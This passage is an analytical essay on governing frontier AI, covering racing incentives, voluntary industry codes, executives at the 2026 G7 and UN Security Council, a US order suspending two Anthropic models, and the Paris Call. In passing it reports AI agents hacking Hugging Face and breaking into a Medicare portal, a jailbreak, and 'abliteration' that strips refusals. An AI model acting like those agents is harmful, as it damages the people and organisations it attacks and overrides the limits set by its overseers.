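A penalty for rushing changes the payoffs. Without one, rushing is always exactly 1 point better than delaying, so delaying becomes the better choice when the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is above 1. If the penalty is 4, the chance of detection has to be above 25%. At 30%, for example, the expected penalty is 1.2, which reduces the value of rushing from 4 to 2.8 if the other company delays, and from 1 to −0.2 if it rushes. Delaying is worth 3 and 0 in those cases, so it is better in both. A penalty of 2 would need a chance above 50%, and a penalty smaller than 1 would not work even if the regulator caught every company that rushed.

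The same test applies to real fines. If a head start of a few weeks were worth $50 million to a developer with $10 billion in revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million could not deter it. The EU's maximum, which would be $300 million for this developer, could deter it if the developer saw more than a one-in-six chance of paying.

The model leaves out several things that might keep a company honest without a regulator, including the fact that developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company delays as long as the other does, but after a single breach both rush in every later round. A company that rushes gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in each later round, so delaying is the better choice if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if each company can see what the other did and believes that later rounds will matter. A developer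 that thinks the next model could decide the race has little reason to care about the rounds after it.

Liability would also make rushing less attractive, even without a fine, because a company would have to pay for the damage that a rushed model caused.

Amodei (2026) also considers reputation a stronger influence on companies than people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in that practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". In the example, delaying would become the better choice if it earned a company more than 1 point in recruits and customers. Amodei is an interested party and his evidence is his own experience, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is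 also "very real".

Companies do sometimes wait when no law requires it. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The delay is a counterexample to the model, but perhaps not a typical one. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, and a leader can accept a six-week delay more easily than a company in fourth place can.

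Two companies in this position would like to agree to delay together and punish whoever cheats, but competition law often forbids such agreements between rivals. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to giving the leading labs a waiver, arguing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

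The example also counts only the companies' gains and losses. If a rushed model helps someone attack a hospital network, most of the harm falls on people who are not in the table.

### Does a code hold back the law?

A signed pledge can give a government a reason to put off legislation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the researcher Wagner, who warned of "ethics washing", in which ethics becomes the easy option for those unable or unwilling to regulate. The columnist Parmy Olson reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wanted governments to move on from pledges at the 2025 Paris summit. He thought they should have required companies to test new systems before release and share the results. Olson compares the delay in regulating AI to the delay in requiring seatbelts, which became mandatory in the 1960s only after thousands of deaths.

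The accord that six developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 looks like an example of this. President Trump and the companies called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as requiring the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Two months later, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI.

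But two months is a short time for Congress, which had passed no such law before the accord either. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law. Elsewhere, codes have not prevented legislation. The EU finished its AI Act after the G7 published the Hiroshima code, and California passed SB 53 sixteen months after the Seoul summit. Codes probably displace law most where a government was already looking for a reason not to legislate.

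### Credit for signing

A company gets some of the benefit of a pledge when it signs, before it has done anything to fulfil it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how this can mislead the public. Without a common code, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can use the differences to tell which ones are serious. Once they have all signed the same code, they look alike. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Signing also gives a company some protection after an accident, because it can argue that it was following accepted practice.

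One defence of the practice is that few companies would sign if they got nothing for it. A public promise also makes a company easier to embarrass, because critics can quote it, as the British parliamentarians did when they accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

That defence depends on whether outsiders can find out what a company does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes self-reporting as the only form of accountability in the labs' commitments. The White House accord adds independent audits, but Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said the audits companies were proposing that September would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the details were settled and public (Huamani and Chan). *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways to govern AI models while they are in use, concludes that companies cannot carry out the necessary verification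 by voluntary means alone, because it needs a third party that others trust. An industry could set up such a body itself, though the paper does not count that as pure self-regulation.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose in industries that the public and the government did not trust, including the chemical industry. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

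Responsible Care was a lot like the Hiroshima code. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

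Unlike the AI codes, this one had results that outsiders could measure. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1990 to 1996, using plants' reported emissions weighted by toxicity. They found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong. This is the opposite of the fear that the worst companies will stay away, and it may be a worse problem, because membership can make a heavy polluter look as clean as the other members.

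King and Lenox concluded that joining the programme did not make companies improve faster. In some of their calculations, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. That gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were more cautious about claiming that the programme did harm.

The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. The programme may have spurred non-members by drawing public attention to them. If so, it did some good, though not in the way its designers intended. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them appear to pollute more than they did.

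King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to police themselves. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them.

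Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete much harder than nuclear operators do. The AI Office can give companies a reason to follow the EU's code of practice through the threat of enforcement. The Seoul commitments have no such regulator behind them, except where a law happens to cover the same conduct.

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, lists what the more successful programmes have in common. They have an outside threat that disciplines members, a forum for revising the rules and, often, third parties that check compliance. Basta, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, says that Responsible Care later made compliance and audits mandatory, and praises the industry for going further than others. A weak code can therefore become stronger, but the chemical industry had years to make those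 changes.

These are only two industries, and chemical pollution is easier to count than the risk of losing control of an AI system. King and Lenox could do their study because the US had detailed rules on publicly reporting emissions. Nobody has equivalent figures for AI developers, so even if the Hiroshima code had halved the number of dangerous incidents since 2023, there would be no way to show it.

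### The case for voluntary codes

The main advantage of voluntary codes is speed. Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development on 12 September 2026, and six companies signed the White House accord 17 days later. In the same essay he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and the evaluators had begun work by the end of November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and did not need to wait for legislation (Huamani and Chan). Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre.

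Companies can also revise a code as they learn more. Amodei argues that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have been a mistake. Anthropic expected AI to pose serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore favoured starting with transparency and adding stricter rules once there was evidence to base them on. This is a good argument for leaving some technical details open, but a weaker one for leaving out deadlines for reporting incidents, which do not depend on knowing what the next model can do. The same flexibility also lets companies loosen their promises quickly, as several have.

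A third advantage of voluntary codes is that they can apply across borders. A developer can follow one safety policy wherever it operates, including in countries that have no law on frontier AI, and Chinese and American companies can sign the same text without either government ratifying it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts this uniformity as a weakness, because companies decide the scope of their policies and apply them everywhere, whatever local people would prefer. Both points seem right, but for a country with no rules of its own, a foreign company's policy may still be better than nothing.

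Voluntary practice can also give lawmakers something to copy, as the safety frameworks from Seoul seem to have done. Legislators can see from the early versions which parts companies tend to leave vague. This help to lawmakers is probably the best reason to prefer a weak code to none, though it only applies if a legislature eventually acts.

Some defenders think self-regulation can be more than a stopgap. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the White House accord a positive step in many ways but accepts that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

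### Company leaders who want binding rules

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the risks had become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties and an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published their own plans by mid-July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

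Pressure also came from within AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees and executives asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow development, according to *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei went further, writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. VandeHei and Allen, who report these statements, also quote Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, as saying there is "no path forward without regulation".

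A chief executive could want legal limits on their own company for purely selfish reasons, as the two-developer example shows. Each developer would rather have 3 than 1, but neither can get 3 by acting alone. A law that punishes whoever rushes would leave both better off.

Opponents suspect a different selfish motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small companies cannot. Karpf, who favours regulation, objects to letting the industry decide how to regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the leading company. Terry (2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

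Sacks's objection is fair against a law that treats every developer alike, but weaker against one like California's, whose main duties fall only on the largest developers. Exempting small companies carries a risk, since they can also release dangerous models. A company's support for regulation in general is a poor guide to how strict a law it would accept, as Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft bill suggests.

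## How did AI executives come to sit with heads of government?

Some of the company heads who asked for binding rules in 2026 made their case to heads of government in person. Executives had attended every meeting in the AI summit series since 2023, but mostly in separate sessions, on stage or by video. At Evian in June 2026 they had lunch at the leaders' table, and in September three of them briefed the UN Security Council. Meeting leaders in person is weak evidence of influence by itself. It gives executives more influence if the leaders still have a text to change, and less if somebody in the room can contradict the executives.

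### The precedent at Deauville

French President Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to the G8 summit (the G7 plus Russia) at Deauville in May 2011. Kirton counts this as the only time before Evian that the leaders met companies in a formal summit session. Businesses normally reach the leaders through the Business 7, an engagement group that pushes a long list of recommendations it has already negotiated.

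Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google were among the guests at the 2011 G8 summit in Deauville. They came from a two-day forum that Sarkozy had convened in Paris, where he had told the industry that only governments legitimately represent the will of the people. Both men warned against regulating the internet too hastily. Free-expression campaigners thought the forum favoured business and held their own press conference. In the Deauville declaration, which no company signed, the leaders set out principles on matters such as privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and noted that internet executives had been present.

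At the 2011 summit in Deauville, executives asked leaders to hold back on regulation. When France hosted again in 2026, at Evian, the heads of the leading AI labs asked for common standards instead.

### Executives at the AI summits

At Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak kept most of the diplomacy separate from the company session. The declaration was published the day before the company heads met a smaller group of governments, without China, behind closed doors. The executives therefore could not change it, but they helped shape the statement on testing. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

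At the Seoul summit, leaders and executives attended the same session, but by video. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired it on 21 May 2024, and the business figures taking part included Samsung's chairman. The hosts announced the companies' own safety commitments that day. China joined only the ministers' meeting on 22 May.

The Paris summit was much larger and more open. Executives spoke at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall, to an audience that included researchers and campaigners. They also joined heads of state for a private dinner at the Élysée. In New Delhi, the company heads joined Narendra Modi on stage, which gave them publicity and a photograph with a prime minister but no chance to negotiate.

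At Evian, the executives met the leaders in person and in private, in a session of the leaders' own programme. Earlier summits had mostly kept these features separate.

### The order that switched off two models

When the lunch at Evian took place, no one could use two of the most capable AI models in the world, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was for a limited group of users, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model with more safeguards, for the general public. On 12 June, five days before the lunch, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government told it to stop any foreign national from using either model, "whether inside or outside the United States".

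The order covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic called the order an export control directive, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Kirton appears to be mistaken in describing it as an executive order that President Trump signed. Trump did sign an executive order on AI earlier in June, but according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), that order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

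The Commerce Department used its existing powers against one named company, so it did not need a new law, a summit agreement or the company's consent. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the action the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

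The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said that the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had not published its evidence.

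Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having such a power. It wanted a law with a transparent and fair process for blocking unsafe models, much as Amodei proposed in an essay that same month. It complained that this order followed no such process.

Access came back in stages. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Sobhan reports the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the restrictions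 back if it failed.

The order changed what the other governments at Evian had to discuss. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters on his way there that the order showed a need to "build out and diversify". *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, who said losing access to advanced models could leave Europe, Canada and others "in an extremely vulnerable position". Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

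### Who came to lunch at Evian

Emmanuel Macron hosted the lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit, and had personally invited Sam Altman of OpenAI. Behram (2026) notes in *The Company They Keep* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had never attended the same G7 summit. The official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI.

The published lists of participants differ slightly, but together they name 12 companies:

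| Country | Companies |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London), Meta, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Canada | Cohere |
| France | Mistral AI |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Domyn |
| Japan | Sakana AI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |
| India (guest) | Sarvam AI |

Every G7 country therefore had a company at the table, which was surely deliberate. Macron pointed out afterwards that the executives came "from all G7 countries". Choosing companies by nationality is reasonable for a diplomatic lunch, but it is a poor way to find the developers whose models are most dangerous. The lists include Black Forest Labs, best known for generating images, and Synthesia, best known for video presenters, but not Microsoft or xAI, two American companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

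The leaders of the G7's guest countries joined the discussion, but China and most of the countries where people use these companies' models were absent. The lists also include no trade union, consumer group or independent scientist. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. So Amodei had lunch with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department had shut off his company's best models five days earlier.

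Kirton argues that it made practical sense to include the executives because no G7 leader is an expert on AI, and the release of Mythos had shocked all of them by exposing how vulnerable their countries' computer systems were. He also thought the executives could tell Trump things that allies could not easily say, such as that the US could not secure its own networks without help from trusted friends. The companies themselves wanted coordination so that they would not have to comply with eight different sets of rules.

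### What the executives proposed

The organisers kept the press out of the lunch. Most of what the public knows about the speeches comes from Axios' *New global order*, which confirmed some of the remarks by Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The public knows much less about what the other nine companies said or how the leaders answered.

Altman warned, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". People Matters' *‘Don’t leave AI rulemaking to companies like mine’* also quotes his next sentence: "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules." He proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. He also said that OpenAI, as an American company, would follow American law, but that it respected the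 sovereignty of the other democracies in the room.

Hassabis also wanted a body to set standards, but he wanted it to be "U.S.-led" and to work closely with other democracies. He told the leaders they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", the point at which technology advances so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Amodei asked the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI. All three wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

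After the lunch, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that governments and labs were coming to support the idea of a US-led forum for democratic countries. He said agreeing on standards could help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". This was attractive to a country that had just lost access to two of them, but it also meant that access would depend on a process led by the government that had cut it off. OpenAI was one of the companies that would benefit, and the other companies did not immediately confirm Lehane's account when Axios asked.

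Some executives were also there to find customers. Aidan Gomez said Cohere's focus at the summit was to extend its partnerships on "sovereign AI" from Canada and Germany to the whole G7. Sovereign AI means systems whose models, data and computers a country or company controls itself. Altman met many of the leaders one to one, and they repeatedly told him that their countries wanted the AI companies to be dependable partners.

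### What the leaders said afterwards

Trump called the meeting "excellent". He said AI was "going to be the biggest thing ever", that it was "both great and could be bad", and that the US was leading China. He did not commit to a forum in those remarks.

Macron announced the platform for common standards, which the leaders' texts do not mention. He said that political and business leaders could no longer ignore AI's effects on democracy, and that the answer to the risks of frontier models could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies". According to People Matters, he also criticised the American restrictions on foreigners. He said ministers would meet in September to finalise the plan.

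Carney responded to the recent loss of access by warning against dependence on a few providers, and said countries would be making a strategic mistake if they failed to learn from it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, responded to the same event by stressing how closely the European and American technology and financial systems depend on each other.

The executives probably had no chance to change the leaders' nine written statements. Macron thanked the negotiators for months of work on them and announced their adoption straight after the lunch, and such texts are rarely redrafted over a meal. The executives were useful to the leaders for the discussion itself and for any plans that later came out of it, such as the trusted partners scheme.

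### Three executives at the Security Council

France held the Security Council's monthly presidency in September and convened a ministerial meeting on AI and international security. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it on the 23rd, during the yearly gathering of world leaders in New York. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to get knowledge with dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry.

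People from AI companies had briefed the Council before. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spoke in December 2024. But in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, the briefers were UN Secretary-General António Guterres and two academics. Chief executives first came in 2026, when three of the four briefers ran companies.

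Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first, as The Brussels Times had reported he would in *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman spoke next, in person. Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video.

Delangue had an unusual reason to be there, because OpenAI's agents had hacked his company in July, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. The Council therefore heard from both OpenAI and the company its agents had attacked. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach.

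*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio criticised the other speakers' industry, accusing the companies of admitting to catastrophic risks while offering "no convincing technical solutions". He rejected the argument that competition forces the labs to hurry, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also called for governments to license frontier AI.

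Anthropic's six-week delay supports him, but a lab that waits alone still risks being overtaken. That risk is an argument for the licences Bengio wants, even if the companies are not blameless.

The executives' proposals were more detailed than those reported from Evian. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises them:

- Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure it. He asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, a fast way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new vulnerabilities.
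- Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.
- Delangue proposed that companies should have to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He thought the biggest danger was powerful AI that only a few companies or countries had, and asked for more open-source tools. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

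Delangue's proposal suits his company, which hosts open models, just as Altman's and Amodei's suit large labs that already test their own models. Still, outsiders could use agent traces to check a developer's account of an incident, and none of the summit texts provides a way to do this.

### How the US, China and others answered

Speaking for the US, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said concerns about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* reports. The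 heads of two leading American labs had asked the Council for common international standards, but their government opposed the kind of structure that might enforce them.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight. He also said countries should be free to choose their AI technology, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique", and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He was responding to the idea of a club of democracies, which the executives had supported at Evian. He also promoted open-source models, which fits China's commercial interests because most leading Chinese developers release them.

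No Chinese companies spoke at the Security Council meeting. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, cites a Reuters report that two of them were expected to brief the Council. Accounts of the meeting name only the four briefers, and nobody has publicly explained why the two Chinese companies did not speak.

British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the executives, who he said were telling governments that preventing disaster could not be left to companies. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He promised to put the control of AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Russia's representative, Alexander Repkin, wanted states to decide on controls at national level and any dialogue to be between governments. That would exclude company heads from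 any negotiations that follow.

The public could follow the Council meeting but not the lunch at Evian. The meeting was a briefing, so members had no text to agree on. The Council has 15 members, so most countries again had no seat, and no workers' or consumers' organisations briefed it.

### How the sessions compare

| Session | Who invited the executives | Notable absences | Public? | Was the governments' text settled beforehand? |
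|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deauville, May 2011 | France | Civil society, most countries | No | Probably |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK | China, trade unions | No | Yes, the declaration came out the day before |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | China, most other countries | Mostly not | Probably |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Fewer than elsewhere | Speeches yes, dinner no | Largely |
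| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Fewer than elsewhere | Yes, on stage | Unclear |
| Evian, June 2026 | France | China, civil society, trade unions, most countries | No | Almost certainly |
| Security Council, September 2026 | France | Chinese companies, trade unions, most countries | Yes | No text planned |

### Peers of heads of state, or invited witnesses?

Axios concluded from the Evian summit that AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". Its evidence was mostly about protocol. Altman and Hassabis sat on either side of Trump, and Amodei sat beside Macron. Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang each posed with Macron in front of the French flag, in the chair that a visiting president or prime minister normally uses. Behram says, more cautiously, that the executives had become "courted guests" of a forum that had until recently treated them as subjects of regulation.

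This is partly true. Governments need what these companies make and cannot easily make it themselves, which gives the companies bargaining power that ordinary business guests lack. But the order of 12 June is strong evidence against the idea that they are equivalent to states. After one letter from one government department, Anthropic, a company worth nearly $1 trillion, withdrew its best products worldwide within hours, even though it thought the order was wrong. The executives at Evian also had no vote on the leaders' texts and no right to come back the following year, because the host chooses whom to invite.

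On the other reading, executives attend as witnesses because they know things governments need to learn. This fits the Security Council much better than Evian. At the Council, the executives spoke in public, beside a scientist who disputed their companies' claims about themselves. At Evian, nobody known to have been in the room had both the expertise and the independence to do that. Leaders could have asked one lab about another's claims, but the three largest labs agreed on the main points.

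Even at the UN Security Council, people who give briefings are witnesses only in a loose sense, because members usually read prepared statements instead of questioning them. Neither the Council nor the G7 can compel an executive to attend, answer questions or hand over documents, whereas a national parliament often can.

For Evian, "supplier" may be the most accurate description of the companies. The leaders wanted reliable access to advanced models, several companies wanted their business, and both sides had just learned that Washington could interrupt the supply. A government can reasonably consult its suppliers, but it would not normally ask them to judge the safety of their own products, least of all in private. Guterres made a related argument when the Council returned to technology on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his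 view that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard.

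## What do texts signed by both governments and companies commit them to?

Governments and AI companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, less than seven weeks after three company heads briefed the Security Council. One of the developers' promises bears directly on the worst incidents of the year. They agreed to have a way of shutting down a model even while they are training it or using it internally. Most of their other promises are looser than those companies made at Seoul. The Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation published in December after talks with several AI companies, are looser still, and it is doubtful whether any company has signed them.

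### Who owes what to whom

Under an ordinary law, a company owes a duty to the public and a regulator enforces it. In a joint text, companies and governments can also make promises that depend on each other, which would suit incident reporting well. OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare breach came late and then went unread in a public inbox. A joint text could have addressed both problems by having the company promise a warning within a fixed number of hours and the government promise an address where someone is on duty.

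In the full text that the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, "we" refers to governments and companies alike, and all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. A government ensures compliance by inspecting companies and punishing violations, whereas a company does so by following the standards itself. If a developer ignored a standard, it is unclear whether the governments that signed the text would also have broken their commitment.

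It is also unclear which authorities would set the standards. Of the ten companies that signed on the first day, only Cohere, Mistral, Sakana AI and Synthesia are from countries whose governments signed then or soon afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are American, and the US did not sign. The EU's AI Office supervises frontier developers that sell in Europe, but the EU did not sign either. So the text mostly ties companies to governments that are not their main regulators. Those governments are still customers and possible victims, as Australia was, so they have a decent reason to want a promise from a foreign developer, but the promise gives them little power if the developer breaks it.

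### The three commitments

The signatories began with three points on which they said the day's discussions had reached consensus: regulation should be clear, understandable and predictable; transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification need immediate results; and rigorous standards for evaluating models are an "absolute necessity". The Élysée's English version includes the word "verification", but the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published does not. None of the commitments depends on the word, but the difference suggests that the wording was still changing on the day of signature.

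Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026) has only "sécurité" in its title, where the English title has "safety and security". The shorter title does not narrow the subject, because the French opening sentence names both ideas separately ("sûre, sécurisée").

Three commitments follow: on evaluation, on responsibility, and on sharing information. The table sorts their main contents by who made each promise.

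| Subject | Who promised | What they promised | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Governments, researchers and developers | To establish one for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No date |
| Test results | All signatories | To publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or format |
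| Outside evaluation | Developers | To support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers | To have mechanisms for stopping a model, including in training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Incident alerts | Governments, researchers and developers | To share information and work on early warning | No duty to report a given incident |
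| Liability | Governments | To recognise that laws should clarify who answers for large-scale damage | No promise to pass a law |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels | No date |

Besides the qualification quoted in the table, developers promise to support outside evaluators only "as appropriate" and in ways consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites testers of its own choosing can presumably continue to do so. The passage on national standards is firmer about independent evaluation, but a national authority would first have to set or recognise a standard.

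The shutdown promise is better than the Seoul pledge because it clearly covers internal systems, such as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. But developers promised only to have a shutdown switch. They did not agree on the level of danger at which they would use it, or on who would decide.

The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of a model that others have downloaded. That matters for Mistral, which lets anyone download its models. Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, but made no specific promise about it.

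The signatories called rapid alert systems for incidents "essential". They want companies and governments to share timely information on serious cyber incidents, on incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and on early signs of serious harm. But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". That wording would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia any sooner than the 83 days it took.

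Governments made their clearest promise to whistleblowers. Employees and others with good reason to worry about a systemic risk should have a channel for reporting it without being punished in court or at work. Anyone can check whether a government has opened one, and the promise applies whether or not the employer signed. The UK signed, for instance, so a British channel ought to be open to Google DeepMind's staff in London even though Google did not sign. It would protect an engineer in San Francisco much less, because protection against dismissal there depends on American law.

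The Paris Call is partly a bargain, because companies get something in return. Governments want clearer liability rules both to protect victims, including those in other countries, and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Clear rules make it easier for companies to plan.

The signatories set no deadline for these commitments and no date for a follow-up meeting. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes leaders will ratify a global agreement at the Manchester summit that November. The summit would take place a year after the Paris Call and have a different host.

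### Who signed and who stayed away

The first-day signatories, as the Prime Minister of Canada listed them, were:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
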